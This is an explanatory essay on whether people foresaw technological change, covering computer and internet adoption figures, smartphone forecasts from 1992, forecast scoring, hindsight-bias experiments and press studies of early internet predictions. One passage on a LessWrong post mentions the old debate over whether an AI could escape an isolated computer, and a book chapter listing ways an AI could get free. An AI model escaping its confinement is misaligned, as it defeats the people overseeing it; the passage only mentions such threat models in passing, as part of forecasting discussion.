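# Did people see it coming? Surveys of expert and public opinion on the pace and foreseeability of technological change, from computers to AI

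## The question of whether people saw a technological change coming

After a technology has changed daily life, people disagree about how obvious the change was beforehand. Some recall it as plain to anyone paying attention, while others recall hardly anyone expecting it. Researchers who study foreseeability try to settle such disagreements by examining what people expected of a technology before it spread, what they could have expected from the evidence they had, and how accurate their forecasts were. Much of the historical material concerns computers, the internet and mobile phones, which went from rare to common in households within a few decades and were the subject of many predictions. Artificial intelligence (AI) is the current case, and its outcome is still unknown.

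The evidence includes old articles and speeches, expert surveys, public opinion polls, and forecasts that give probabilities. It also includes people's later recollections, but these are less reliable because of hindsight bias, the tendency to judge an event as more predictable once one knows its outcome.

### An argument about smartphones

People who argue about AI often cite older technologies as precedents. Marius Hobbhahn's *The next decades might be wild* (December 2022) told a speculative story about how the world might look if enough computing power for transformative AI arrived around 2036. An argument followed over one comparison with smartphones and computers. According to that comparison, a prediction made in 1990 or 2000 that these devices would outnumber people by 2020 would have sounded wild, so the idea that human-level AIs will outnumber people by 2050 may sound wild today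 and still be right.

The rejoinder was that this is bad history. By 1990, Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip) had held for 15 years, and a fifth of British homes had a personal computer. By 2000, the British share had doubled to 40%, and the web had reached 40% of North America. According to the rejoinder, anyone who knew these things would not have been surprised by the prediction, though someone in 1980 would have been.

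Someone replied by asking what the average pundit and the average employee of a technology company thought. That something should have been obvious doesn't mean anyone believed it. They also predicted that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a human professional can) would arrive by 2030, and that people would then say it should have been totally obvious in 2022.

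### Checking the adoption figures

The rejoinder's numbers are fairly accurate. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Households With a Computer and Internet Use* (2010) provides a long series for the United States, and an earlier Census Bureau report adds 1998.

| Year | US households with a computer | US households with internet use at home |
|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 8.2% | no data |
| 1989 | 15.0% | no data |
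| 1993 | 22.9% | no data |
| 1997 | 36.6% | 18.0% |
| 1998 | 42.1% | 26.2% |
| 2000 | 51.0% | 41.5% |
| 2003 | 61.8% | 54.7% |

So 40% for the internet in 2000 is right for American households but would have been badly wrong for some other rich countries. In a May 2002 letter printed in Hansard (2002), the record of the UK Parliament, Britain's National Statistician put household internet access in 2000 at 32% in the UK, 54% in Sweden and 12% in France.

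The rejoinder's figure for British computer ownership in 2000 was slightly too low. The official figure was 44%, according to an earlier letter in Hansard. The claim of 20% in 1990 is harder to confirm. *Lots of shopping still to be done*, a commentary in the Independent that appears to date from the early 1990s, gives 20% of households. Some years later, Charles Arthur reported in the same paper government figures of 9% for 1984 and 29% for what was probably the late 1990s. The 1990 figure falls between those, so it is plausible but not well established. Gordon Moore published his observation in 1965, so Moore's law had run for 25 years by 1990. The rejoinder's figure of 15 years is right if one counts from his 1975 revision, but otherwise it understates the rejoinder's own case.

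Mobile phones came later and spread faster. Arthur reported that someone had one at a fifth of British addresses. The UK Housing Review's *Tenure, cars, consumer durables and second dwellings in Great Britain* records that 65% of households had one by 2001–02, and a later table in the Review gives 80% for 2006. Another figure from the 2022 argument, that mobile phone ownership rose from 20% to 50% between 2010 and 2013, can't be right for Britain and presumably referred to smartphones.

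### What an adoption curve proves

An observer in about 1990 who had only the American computer ownership figures for 1984 and 1989 could have reached different forecasts for 2000, depending on the method. A straight line through the two points gives 30%, and constant percentage growth gives 57%. An S-shaped logistic curve, a common model for the spread of household goods, assumes that the log-odds of ownership, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) for an ownership share *p*, rise by the same amount every year. They rose from −2.42 in 1984 to −1.73 in 1989, and eleven more years at that rate bring them to −0.24, a share of 44%.

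The true figure was 51%, so the S-curve and constant growth were both fairly close and the straight line was far off. The projections differ much more by 2015, when the straight line gives 50%, the S-curve 86%, and constant growth an impossible 350% or so. The actual share in 2015 was 79%, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Computer and Internet Use in the United States*. Anyone could see a rise in 1990, but predicting how far it would go depended on the choice of curve, and two data points were not enough to settle that choice.

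There was no such curve for the internet in 1990, because the Census Bureau did not collect figures on home access before 1997. Someone who expected then that most homes would be online had to rely on other evidence, such as the growth of academic networks or the falling price of modems. By 2000 the trend was steep and public. The rejoinder covers both dates without distinguishing them, but it is much stronger for 2000.

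The share of households with a computer can never pass 100%, so that curve alone also couldn't lead anyone to expect more devices than people. An observer in 1990 would have had to imagine each person carrying a computer around, which goes beyond expecting most homes to have one.

Above all, the curve is evidence about computers, not about people's beliefs, which were the subject of the question in the reply. Using the curve to answer that question requires assuming that people knew the trend and drew the conclusion. That assumption might be true, but it needs its own evidence.

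### Foreseen, foreseeable, obvious

Much of the 2022 argument comes from running three ideas together.

- A change was *foreseen* if a stated group actually expected it at a stated time.
- It was *foreseeable* if people could have expected it from the evidence then available, whether or not anyone did.
- Its *obviousness* is the share of a stated group that, before the event, gave it at least a stated probability, for example 50%.

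Someone can correctly predict an unforeseeable change by a lucky guess. A change can also be foreseeable without anyone foreseeing it, if the evidence is available but nobody puts it together. The rejoinder offered good evidence that the spread of computers was foreseeable and then concluded that people foresaw it, which does not follow.

Obviousness is the share of a group whose forecasts are above a chosen threshold, which differs from the group's average forecast. If ten people each give an event a 40% chance, their average is 40%, but the event's obviousness at a threshold of 50% is zero. If five of them instead say 80% and five say 0%, the average is still 40%, but obviousness is 50%. Half of this second group could later say truthfully that they saw the event coming, and half that they did not. Lowering the threshold to 30% raises obviousness to 100% in the first group and leaves it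 at 50% in the second, so any claim that something "was obvious" must specify a group, a date and a threshold.

Whether people could see a change coming also depended on the evidence around them. According to the May 2002 letter in Hansard, 80% of British households headed by a professional had a home computer in the year to March 2001, against 24% of those headed by an unskilled worker and 7% of those headed by someone aged 75 or over. A solicitor in 2000 who judged the future by her friends' homes would have thought the change had already happened, while a retired labourer doing the same would have seen almost no sign of it. Both had access to the national statistics, but probably few people form their expectations by reading them.

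### Capability, adoption, social effects and pace

The answer to "Did they see it coming?" also depends on what "it" means. A forecast can be about a technology's capability (what a device will be able to do), its adoption (who will buy it, and how many), its social effects (what will change once people have it), or the pace of any of these. Someone can easily be right about one and wrong about another, as the smartphone shows.

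In July 1992 the computer industry held a conference on handheld devices called Mobile '92. *Personal Communicators* (Slater 1992), an editorial for a trade newsletter on microprocessors, described the product that almost everyone there seemed to want. It would fit in a coat pocket, weigh half a pound, run for days on a charge, have a screen over most of its surface, and cost under $500. It would use a pen, send e-mail and faxes, look up maps and airline schedules, and work as a cellular phone. Apart from the pen and the faxes, this fairly describes a smartphone. People at the conference were therefore close to agreement on what the device should do fifteen years before the iPhone.

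There was no agreement about adoption. Slater wrote that nobody knew how long the technology would take, what it would cost or whether customers would buy it. In the New York Times report on the same conference, which the technology blogger Gruber (2017) reprinted in part, John Sculley, chief executive of Apple, thought that personal communicators could be "the mother of all markets". Andrew Grove, chief executive of Intel, called the idea of one in every pocket "a pipe dream driven by greed".

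Gruber takes this as a vindication of Sculley, who was right about the eventual size of the market, but the market developed slowly. *Personal Digital Assistants on Hold* (O'Connor, 1992) reported that by November 1992 companies had put the handheld revolution on hold, before the first device reached the shops. Apple's Newton then sold in small numbers relative to its publicity, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Second Coming of Personal Communicators* (1994). An investor who acted on Sculley's view in 1992 would probably have lost money for years, while one who listened to Grove would have done well until some point in the 2000s. Neither man's remark, as quoted, specifies a date, so which of them looks right depends on the year in which the remarks are judged.

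The Times described the device as a tool for travelling executives, and Gruber counts this among the forecast's main errors. The forecast mistakenly treated high prices as lasting, though its reasoning was sound enough in 1992. Slater expected the device to cost well over $1,000 for at least a few years and noted monthly cellular bills of about $75, which businesses would pay and most consumers would not.

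Forecasts of social effects are rarer in this material. Kimball Brown, an analyst at the market research firm Dataquest, made one in The Christian Science Monitor's *Here Comes New Wave of Personal Digital Assistants* (1994). He said handheld devices would catch on as personal computers had, until "you won't be able to do your job without one". He was right about many jobs, though he gave no year either.

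Hobbhahn's AI story has the same structure. In early April 2023, less than four months after publishing it, he added a note that he now expected many of the developments he had placed in the 2030s to happen before 2030. He did not change the list of developments.

### Who said it, and when

Sculley, Grove and Brown are all *pundits*, people who comment on technology in public, whether as journalists, analysts or executives. The question in the 2022 reply also covered *technology workers*, meaning employees of computing, internet or AI companies, whether or not they do research or speak in public. The general public is a third group. The groups overlap, since Sculley was also an Apple employee, but what a chief executive says when launching a product is poor evidence of what engineers at the company think. The statements at Mobile '92 therefore don't establish what those engineers, or people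 outside the industry, thought.

When an opinion was recorded matters as much as who held it. *Contemporaneous evidence* is a record of opinion made before the outcome was known. A *retrospective judgement* is a statement made after the outcome about what people expected or could have expected. Writers often mix the two. Gruber's post, for example, reprints quotations from 1992 that were selected in 2017.

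In 1980 Motorola forecast 207,399 wireless phones in ten major American markets for the year 2000. Time, which found the forecast in 2014, compared it with the 109 million users in the whole country by 2000 and put the gap at 400 times (the division actually gives about 525). The comparison is inexact, because ten markets are not a country and it is unclear whether the forecast meant yearly sales, total sales or subscribers. But even if the ten markets held only a tenth of American users, the forecast would still be too low by a factor of about 50. This is contemporaneous evidence that Motorola badly underestimated the growth of mobile phones. Time's explanation, that people at Motorola could not see what economies of scale would do to prices, is a retrospective judgement that the forecast figures cannot confirm.

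An older source suggests the opposite. In *World's First Cell Phone* (1973), a magazine article on Motorola's prototype, a company executive named Mitchell expected "heavy usage by widely diverse groups", among them journalists, doctors and housewives. Motorola may have foreseen the mass market in 1973 and forgotten it by 1980. But Mitchell also had reason to sound confident in public, because Motorola was trying to persuade the Federal Communications Commission not to give AT&T a monopoly of cellular service, as Invention & Technology's *Hold The Phone* recounts. His statement, though made at the time, may therefore be a poor guide to what he believed.

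### Samples and scores

Quotations alone can't show what a whole group expected. In a *probability sample*, every member of the population has a known chance of selection, so researchers can project the results to the population and calculate the likely error. For a simple random sample of 1,000 people of whom half say yes, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000), or about 3 percentage points. A *canvassing* is an opt-in survey of invited people, and its results describe only those who answered. It has no margin of error, and collecting more answers doesn't make it representative if the people who care most about the subject are the ones who reply. The hundreds of officials and investors at Mobile '92 who agreed that the new devices could make fortunes were self-selected in much the same way, because they had paid to attend a conference on handheld devices.

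If respondents give probabilities, one can also score them. The usual measure is the *Brier score*, the mean squared difference between forecast probabilities and outcomes:

BS = (1/N) × Σ (fᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here N is the number of events, fᵢ is the probability the forecaster gave event i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 otherwise. A perfect score is 0, and a forecaster who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25.

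Someone in 1990 might have asked whether, by 2000, more than half of American households would have a computer and whether more than half would use the internet at home. The first happened (51.0%) and the second did not (41.5%). An imaginary enthusiast who gave them probabilities of 90% and 80% would score (0.1² + 0.8²)/2 = (0.01 + 0.64)/2 = 0.325, which is worse than the 0.25 she would get by giving both 50%. A more cautious forecaster who gave 70% and 40% would score (0.3² + 0.4²)/2 = (0.09 + 0.16)/2 = 0.125. The enthusiast's forecast was the better one on computers. Her internet forecast was only a year early, since American households passed the halfway mark in 2001, but it scored badly because the question asked about 2000.

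The formula also gives forecasters no reason to report a probability other than the one they believe. If someone believes that an event has probability *p* and reports *f*, her expected score is p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f², which is lowest when f = p. With only two events, luck can still outweigh skill, so a serious comparison takes dozens of questions.

Very little of the material from the 1990s can be scored this way. One of the more precise forecasts appears in the 1994 Los Angeles Times article, where Mickey Shulhoff, president of Sony's American company, said he wouldn't be surprised to find personal communicators in 40% of American households by 2005. The forecast has a number and a date but no probability, since "wouldn't be surprised" could mean 20% or 70%. It also doesn't define "personal communicator", so it is unclear whether an ordinary mobile phone of 2005 would count.

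## How knowing the outcome changes judgements of what was obvious

Because there are so few usable forecasts from the 1990s, the easiest way to learn whether people saw computers or mobile phones coming would be to ask those who were adults at the time. Psychologists have tested how reliable the answers to such questions are, using events that were over within weeks or were so obscure that participants were unlikely to know how they had ended. They found hindsight bias in most of these experiments. *Hindsight Bias* (Roese and Vohs, 2012) puts the number of scholarly papers on the subject above 800. Most of the evidence comes from two experimental designs.

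### Recalling a forecast

In the *memory design*, people make a forecast, learn the outcome, and then try to recall their forecast. Fischhoff and Beyth (1974), in *I Knew It Would Happen*, used an early version to study forecasts of President Nixon's visits to Peking and Moscow in 1972. They gave students at two Israeli universities a list of fifteen possible outcomes of a trip (for example, that Nixon would meet Mao at least once, or that the United States and the USSR would agree on a joint space programme) and asked for the probability of each. They didn't mention that there would be a second round. Weeks or months later, they gave the students the same list in a different order and asked them to write down the same probabilities again or, where they had forgotten, the probabilities they would have given on the eve of the trip. The students then marked which outcomes they believed had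 happened. This last step mattered because they often disagreed with each other and with the newspapers.

For events they believed had happened, about three-quarters of the students remembered giving higher probabilities than they really had. For events they believed had not happened, 57% remembered giving lower probabilities than they really had, a figure chance alone could easily explain. The bias also seemed more common after a longer delay. For events that had happened, 67% of students showed it after two weeks and 84% after several months, though the difference just misses the usual threshold of statistical significance. A question about 1990 involves a delay of more than thirty years, far longer than any in this experiment.

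Fischhoff and Beyth also fitted lines to the median recollections. A student who had originally forecast *x*% typically recalled a forecast of (54 + 0.37*x*)% if they thought the event had happened, and (7 + 0.63*x*)% if they thought it had not.

| Original forecast | Typical recollection, event believed to have happened | Typical recollection, event believed not to have happened |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 20% |
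| 50% | 73% | 39% |
| 80% | 84% | 57% |

A student who had given an event a 20% chance would thus typically remember having thought it more likely than not. If seeing an event coming means having given it more than a 50% chance, that student would be wrongly counted as having seen it coming.

The lines may overstate the bias. The students' forecasts were fairly accurate, so the events that happened were mostly ones they had thought likely. A student who had given such an event an unusually low probability, then forgotten that answer and estimated again, would tend to give a higher one even without knowing the outcome. The study couldn't measure this effect because it had no group that recalled its forecasts before the trip. But fresh estimates alone shouldn't produce a net rise, because unusually high answers would fall about as often as unusually low ones rose.

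Some students also dropped out between rounds. Of the 174 who made forecasts, only 53% were in class for the second round, and another 23 answered by post. If those who answered again had better memories than the rest, or a higher opinion of their own forecasts, the results would be biased by an amount that nobody can now work out.

Some students had missed the first round and only said afterwards what they would have forecast. Fischhoff and Beyth compared these answers with the typical forecasts of the other students, and found errors in the same direction about as often as among the others. Very few people wrote down a forecast about computers in 1990, so nearly everyone who now describes what they thought then is in the same position as these students.

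The students also forgot how often events had surprised them. They believed that 10% of the outcomes they had given no chance had happened, as had 16% of those they had given a 5% chance. But when they recalled their predictions, they remembered giving almost everything that happened at least a 30% chance. The Center for the Study of Intelligence, the CIA's research centre, sees the same pattern among intelligence analysts, who seldom appear very surprised by events or allow themselves to.

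### Answering as if one did not know

In the *hypothetical design*, researchers tell one group an outcome, withhold it from another, and compare the groups' estimates of how likely it was. Neither group has to recall anything. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff 2003, a reprint of his 1975 paper) describes three experiments of this type. Students read a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. Some read only the passage. Four other groups read it with a last sentence that gave each group a different outcome: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, a stalemate with a peace settlement, or a stalemate without one. Most of the students in these four groups were therefore given a false outcome. All students then assigned probabilities to the four outcomes.

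Students who were not told the outcome put the probability of a British victory at 34% on average, while students who had read that the British won put it at 57%. The Gurkhas did not actually win, but students who had read that they did put the probability of that outcome at 38%, compared with 21% among students who were not told the outcome.

The three experiments differed in what Fischhoff asked of the students who had read an outcome.

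| Task | Students taking part | Reported outcomes that got a higher probability | Mean rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate the probabilities | about 370 | 24 of 24 | 10.8 points |
| Answer as if you did not know what happened | 80 | 13 of 16 | 9.2 points |
| Guess the answers of students who did not know | 94 | 14 of 16 | 8.7 points |

The rise in the simple estimation task doesn't by itself prove that anyone made a mistake. An outcome is information, so someone who learns that the Gurkhas won may sensibly conclude that they were stronger than they looked. Fischhoff conceded that no one can establish the right probability for a unique event. For example, the fact that there was no nuclear war in the 1960s rules out only a probability of 100%, so it can't show whether an estimate of 7% was right.

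The other two tasks do reveal an error, because the right answer in both is what students who had not been told the outcome said. Students missed it by almost as much when they tried to set the outcome aside as when they made no attempt to. Guessing other students' answers is the task closest to the 2022 question about what the average pundit and the average technology employee had thought. Anyone who answers that question from general impressions knows the outcome and is guessing what people who didn't know it believed.

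Knowing the outcome also changed which facts seemed relevant. The Gurkha passage mentioned that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". On a seven-point scale of relevance, students who weren't told the outcome rated this fact 4.28 on average, while those told that the British had won rated it 5.78. Similarly, someone looking back at 1990 may pick out Moore's law and the British ownership figures from the many facts that were public at the time, partly because she knows that computers later spread.

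Because different people give the two sets of answers, this design can't measure any individual's bias, and it depends on the groups being alike. In the experiment where students answered as if they did not know the outcome, Fischhoff took the uninformed answers from the earlier experiment, so he had not randomly assigned students to the informed and uninformed groups. He did randomise within the informed groups. Students who had read that an outcome happened gave it a probability about 12 points higher, on average, than students who had read something else. This is a somewhat different measure, but it suggests that reusing the earlier answers did not produce the result.

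A harder problem is that the students had no stake in a frontier war of 1814 and no earlier opinion about it. People who lived through the arrival of the internet had both, so the bias could be larger or smaller for them.

A shift of nine or ten points can completely change how obvious an event seems to have been. If everyone in a group gave an event a 42% chance beforehand and now remembers giving it 52%, its obviousness at a threshold of 50% was zero but now seems to have been 100%.

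### Repeating the experiments

Chen, Kwan and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, repeated the experiment from Fischhoff's 1975 paper in which people who know the outcome answer as if they did not. With 890 participants, they found an average effect of *d* = 0.60, where *d* is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation of the answers. If the answers follow a bell curve, the average person who knows the outcome gives it a higher probability than about 73% of those who don't. With no bias, the figure would be 50%. They also repeated a related experiment from Slovic and Fischhoff's *On the psychology of experimental surprises* (1977) and found *d* = 0.40 with 608 participants.

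Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias: A Preregistered Replication Study*, repeated the same Fischhoff experiment with 431 people in Brazil but found no significant difference between those who knew the outcome and those who didn't. Pooling all their comparisons gave *d* = 0.12, which by the same calculation puts the average informed person above only 55% of the uninformed. Their confidence interval, 0.07 to 0.37, is oddly lopsided around that estimate, so one of these numbers may be a misprint. An online list of replications includes another failed replication from 2024, but its description is so similar that it may be an earlier version of the same study.

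The evidence still favours a real effect, since the larger replication found it clearly and the smaller one tended in the same direction. The size of the effect is much less certain. In Fischhoff's data, the rise ranged from 3.6 to 23.4 points depending on the event, so nobody can correct a recollection of the 1990s by subtracting a standard amount.

### Memory, inevitability and foreseeability

*How many hindsight biases are there?*, a 2008 paper by Blank, Nestler and colleagues, separates "I knew it all along" into three partly independent components and tests the idea on political elections. Roese and Vohs give each component a slogan.

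- *Memory distortion* ("I said it would happen") is a false recollection of one's own earlier judgement.
- *Inevitability* ("It had to happen") is the belief that, given the circumstances, no other outcome was possible.
- *Foreseeability* ("I knew it would happen") is the belief that one personally knew, or could have known, what was coming.

Foreseeability in this sense is only an impression. People can feel strongly that an event was foreseeable even when no one could have foreseen it from the evidence available at the time.

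The components of hindsight bias can change independently because they have different causes. Memory distortion occurs when people can't retrieve an old answer, or when new information strengthens the memories that agree with it. The sense that an outcome was inevitable comes mainly from explaining it. In *Hindsight bias and causal attribution*, Nestler, Blank and Von Collani developed a theory in which people find a cause for an outcome and then feel that the outcome had to follow. The sense that it was foreseeable depends more on how easily the explanation comes to mind and on what people would like to believe about themselves.

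People can believe both that an event was bound to happen and that nobody could have known it would. *Hindsight Bias: On Being Wise after the Event* (Blank, Musch and Pohl, 2007) cites a study of Leipzig's Olympic bid in which people held both beliefs. The two are compatible, since a hidden fault, for example, can make a bridge certain to collapse without giving anyone a reason to expect it.

Roese and Vohs caution that the evidence for separating the components is still thin, and that they also influence each other. Someone who is convinced she knew what would happen will tend to think it had to happen.

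Self-interest mostly affects judgements of foreseeability, and it can push them either way. People who feel responsible for a bad outcome tend to say they could never have seen it coming, which excuses them, while onlookers tend to say they knew it would happen, which makes them look perceptive. After Benjamin Netanyahu lost the 1999 Israeli election, his disappointed supporters showed more hindsight bias than his victorious opponents. If the pattern carries over to technology, an executive whose company missed the smartphone would understate how foreseeable it was, and a commentator with nothing at stake would overstate it. Averaging their recollections would not reliably cancel the errors, because onlookers far outnumber responsible executives.

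Distorted memory makes claims that someone foresaw a change less reliable. The other two components can distort judgements of whether the change was foreseeable, even when a person remembers her own forecast perfectly.

### When the outcome was a surprise

Surprise sometimes reminds people that they hadn't expected an event, but it also makes them look for causes. Roese and Vohs report that surprising outcomes can increase the bias if people find a coherent explanation. The event then comes to look inevitable. If people find no explanation, they stay surprised and the bias shrinks. It can even reverse, so that they judge the event less likely than they did before it happened.

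Fischhoff's data fit the first half of this account. The less likely an outcome seemed to students who didn't know it had happened, the more a report of it multiplied its estimated odds. The Nixon experiment may contain an example of reversal. About 60% of the students who had made their forecasts in the Hebrew University's introductory psychology class remembered giving events that didn't happen higher probabilities than they actually had. Fischhoff and Beyth suggested that these students remembered being surprised by what didn't happen because the trips had produced fewer concrete results than many observers expected. They also pointed out that none of the outcomes could have happened if Nixon had cancelled, which was a real possibility beforehand that people may have forgotten later.

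This account predicts a strong hindsight bias about the spread of computers and mobile phones. Their spread surprised many people at the time, but the fact that chips became cheaper and better every year now provides a short and convincing explanation. If the prediction is right, people who were surprised in the 1990s may not remember being surprised, though psychologists would need to test this directly.

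### Trying to correct the bias

Blank, Musch and Pohl write that warning people about hindsight bias has had limited success, and that reducing the bias by a sizeable amount usually takes a great deal of effort.

Asking people to consider alternatives works better. In an experiment that Roese and Vohs describe, physicians read a patient's symptoms and a list of competing diagnoses, and then learned which diagnosis was correct. Those who had to give a reason why each diagnosis might have been true showed less hindsight bias than the others, though they still showed some. Other researchers have found similar results in accounting, law and political analysis.

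Asking people to think of other ways an event could have turned out can also increase hindsight bias, because people judge how plausible an alternative is partly by how easily they can argue for it. In several studies, participants who had to think of ten alternatives found the task hard. They took the difficulty as a sign that the actual outcome had been the likely one all along, and showed more bias than participants who had to think of only two. Roese and Vohs therefore recommend asking for no more than two or three alternatives.

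Imagining that a losing athlete might have won tends to reduce hindsight bias, but imagining that she would have won if she had trained harder can increase it, because that supplies a cause for her defeat.

To apply the method to handheld computers, people would describe how the market might have stayed small. That shouldn't be difficult, because it did stay small for years after Apple launched the Newton. But someone who decides that high prices were the only reason the Newton sold poorly may conclude that success was inevitable once prices fell, and become more certain than before. Even when the method reduces the bias, nobody can tell how much is left without a record from the time.

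Relying on experts doesn't clearly help either. Experts might show less hindsight bias because they make better forecasts and remember them better, but two meta-analyses, which pool results from many studies, disagree about whether they do. According to Roese and Vohs, Christensen-Szalanski and Willham found in 1991 that greater expertise went with less hindsight bias. In 2004 Guilbault and colleagues found no relation. Their analysis deserves more weight because it included more studies and defined expertise more strictly, so an engineer's memory of what engineers expected in 1990 should be trusted no more than anyone else's.

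### The bias as a by-product of learning

According to Blank, Musch and Pohl, Hawkins and Hastie (1990) and Hoffrage, Hertwig and Gigerenzer (2000) see hindsight bias as a natural by-product of adaptive learning. Hoffrage and his colleagues built a model of how it could arise. Someone who has to guess which of two cities is larger relies on clues, such as whether a city has a well-known sports team. When she learns the answer, what she remembers of the clues shifts to fit it, which will help her with similar questions later. If she then can't recall her original guess, she reconstructs it from the adjusted clues, and the result is closer to the truth than the original was.

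There is some evidence that hindsight bias and learning go together. *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating* (Kreis, Hermann and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2023 study by Groß and colleagues in which people estimated values for a set of objects and later recalled their estimates. The bias appeared even when people had learned the true values only of other objects of the same kind, and it came with better estimates for new objects. These participants had never seen the correct answers for the objects they first estimated, so they could not simply have mistaken those answers for their own. Instead, the general knowledge they had gained about that kind of object changed how they remembered their estimates.

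Giving an event a higher probability after it has happened can be correct, depending on what is being judged. Fischhoff and Beyth give the example of an urn that holds red and blue balls in an unknown proportion. Someone draws four balls, putting each one back, and gets two of each colour. The fifth ball is blue. The right probability for blue was 50% before the fifth draw, but it is higher afterwards because the fifth ball is evidence about what the urn contains. If every proportion was equally likely at the start, the new probability is (3 + 1)/(5 + 2) = 4/7, or about 57%.

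A bystander who now says that the fifth ball had a 57% chance of being blue is using the best available estimate of the share of blue balls in the urn. But he would be wrong to say that the person drawing gave it a 57% chance beforehand, or that she should have, since she had seen only four balls.

Someone who knows that chips kept getting cheaper for three decades after 1990 can reasonably conclude that pocket computers had better prospects in 1990 than most people then thought. But nobody in 1990 could use those later price falls as evidence, so they don't make the smartphone foreseeable at that date or show whether people foresaw it.

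Roese and Vohs make a similar distinction with a medical example. A physician finds no tumour on an X-ray that looks normal to the naked eye. A later X-ray shows an unmistakable tumour, and a colleague testifies in court that the first physician should have seen it. The later image should guide the patient's treatment, but it is the wrong standard for judging the earlier diagnosis. The law in many countries likewise allows a court to consider only what the defendant could reasonably have known at the time. Yet experiments have repeatedly found that the outcome influences people asked to judge a defendant's conduct.

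The learning account is therefore a fairly good defence of the human mind, but it gives little reason to trust recollection as evidence and may even be a reason to distrust it. If people overwrite their old clues as they learn, those who learned the most from the arrival of the internet, and now understand it best, could be the least able to recall what they thought before.

### An unsure forecaster

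In *We might be missing some key feature of AI takeoff*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Lukas Gloor (2024) asked whether his sense of having missed something obvious was justified. He had not expected people to protect themselves from Covid without government orders, so he predicted too large a difference between countries with and without lockdowns. He had also not expected ChatGPT to change public attitudes to the risks of AI so much. And he had not considered that companies might routinely connect early general-purpose AI systems to the internet, which would make the old debate about whether an AI could escape from an isolated computer largely irrelevant. He felt that he could have seen these things with a little more effort, but added, "Maybe this is hindsight bias".

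Gloor's best argument that his judgement was more than hindsight is that the forecasts themselves had strange implications. They implied, for example, that everyone would go on eating in restaurants as usual while Covid patients filled the hospitals. A careful person could have noticed how strange this was without knowing what came next, so the argument doesn't use the outcome as evidence. But Gloor knew which oddities to look for because he knew the outcome. A fair test would also count the forecasts that seemed just as strange and came true.

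Gloor thought it would have been asking a lot to expect something like ChatGPT before OpenAI released GPT-2, an early language model, in 2019. He thought it became foreseeable, at least as a possibility, sometime between GPT-2 and its successor GPT-3 in 2020. People tend to date such moments too early. In experiments that Blank, Musch and Pohl describe, participants watched a blurred picture become sharp. Once they knew what it showed, they thought that they and others could have recognised it much sooner than was the case. Other researchers found a similar error in judgements of when the solution to an anagram became obvious.

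One comment under the post shows how a written record can help. The commenter, apparently the AI researcher Kaj Sotala, said he had always had something like the deployment scenario in mind, though without some of its details. He pointed to publications from 2015 and 2018 on the financial incentives to deploy ever more capable systems. The 2018 one, a book chapter, included a diagram in which escape from isolation was only one of several ways an AI could get free. He also distinctly remembered writing similar comments, but he couldn't remember on which website and had no good way to search for them. The publications are evidence that somebody had considered the scenario before ChatGPT, but unless someone finds the comments, the only evidence for them is his memory. Another reader had bought the 2018 book when it came out and read a good part of it, but had never seen the chapter, which was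 number 22.

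## What pundits wrote at the time

What an author learns later cannot change an article she published in 1993, so articles from the time avoid the hindsight bias that affects people's memories of what they expected. Hindsight can still bias the researcher, who knows how things turned out when choosing which articles to read.

Researchers who measure opinion from documents first define a set of texts, such as every article about the internet in ten newspapers over five years, and then read all of them or a random sample. They code each prediction, sorting it by speaker, subject and type. If they also want to measure accuracy, they grade each prediction against what happened. A second person independently codes and grades some of the same statements to check that the results don't depend on who does the reading.

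### Predictions about the internet, 1990 to 1995

Much of this work follows *Forecasting the Telephone* (1983), in which the communications scholar Ithiel de Sola Pool analysed 186 predictions made over 65 years. Book and Frontani, in *Forecasting the Internet* (2002), applied his method to the internet with the help of twelve students at Elon University in North Carolina. They searched Lexis-Nexis, a database of press articles, for texts from 1993 to 1995 that contained "Internet" and a word such as "predict" or "forecast". Because few people used the word "Internet" in 1993, they also tried "computer", "network" and "information superhighway". They concentrated on the New York Times and Wired, a technology magazine founded in 1993, and added Time, Newsweek, other newspapers and *Being Digital*, a 1995 book by Nicholas Negroponte of MIT. They collected 244 statements in total.

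They recorded who made each statement, its field (such as banking or schools), and which of Pool's four types it belonged to. Type A statements predict a use of the technology, type B a use and a resulting change in society, and type C a change in society without a particular use. Type D is everything else. Negroponte's prediction that people would send software agents across the web to assemble a personal newspaper was type A.

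Coders agreed on 89% to 100% of the statements, depending on the stage of the work, but some of that agreement would have happened by chance. Suppose two coders each put 80% of statements in type A and the rest in type B at random. They would agree 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the time. Cohen's kappa, a common correction for chance, is (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement). It is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when agreement is perfect. In this hypothetical case, an observed agreement of 89% gives a kappa of (0.89 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.66.

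Interpretation can also be loose even when agreement on types is high. Book and Frontani quote Donna Hoffman's prediction that the novelty of many commercial websites would fade and a real competition for visitors would begin. They present it first as a forecast of lively competition and a few pages later, without her name, as a forecast of boom and bust.

None of the three codes shows how many of these people said that the internet would transform society and how many doubted it. In the chapter on society, Book and Frontani print about thirty quotations under headings on how the internet would change the world and five under a heading on doubt. They also write that most published predictions about the economy were that the internet would stimulate it. Enthusiasts probably dominated the press, but Book and Frontani chose the quotations as illustrations, so thirty to five is not an estimate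 of opinion. The search also favoured enthusiasts, because people who thought in 1993 that the internet was a minor matter would seldom have written articles predicting that it would stay minor, and Wired would seldom have printed them.

The doubters were mostly journalists. The Washington Post wrote in a 1993 editorial that the information superhighway might never transform anything, and that if it did, the change was "many years, and perhaps decades, away". A New York Times writer described a world of electronic messages and online videos and concluded, "Someday perhaps, but not yet." A Newsweek essayist mocked Negroponte for predicting that people would soon buy books and newspapers over the internet.

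Book and Frontani conclude that these journalists were wrong. The Newsweek essayist was certainly wrong about buying books, but the other two were writing about pace, and there they have a decent case. Home internet use didn't reach half of American households until 2001, eight years after the editorial. A researcher who sorts statements into belief and doubt would count the Post as having failed to see the change coming, even though it judged the timing better than many believers did.

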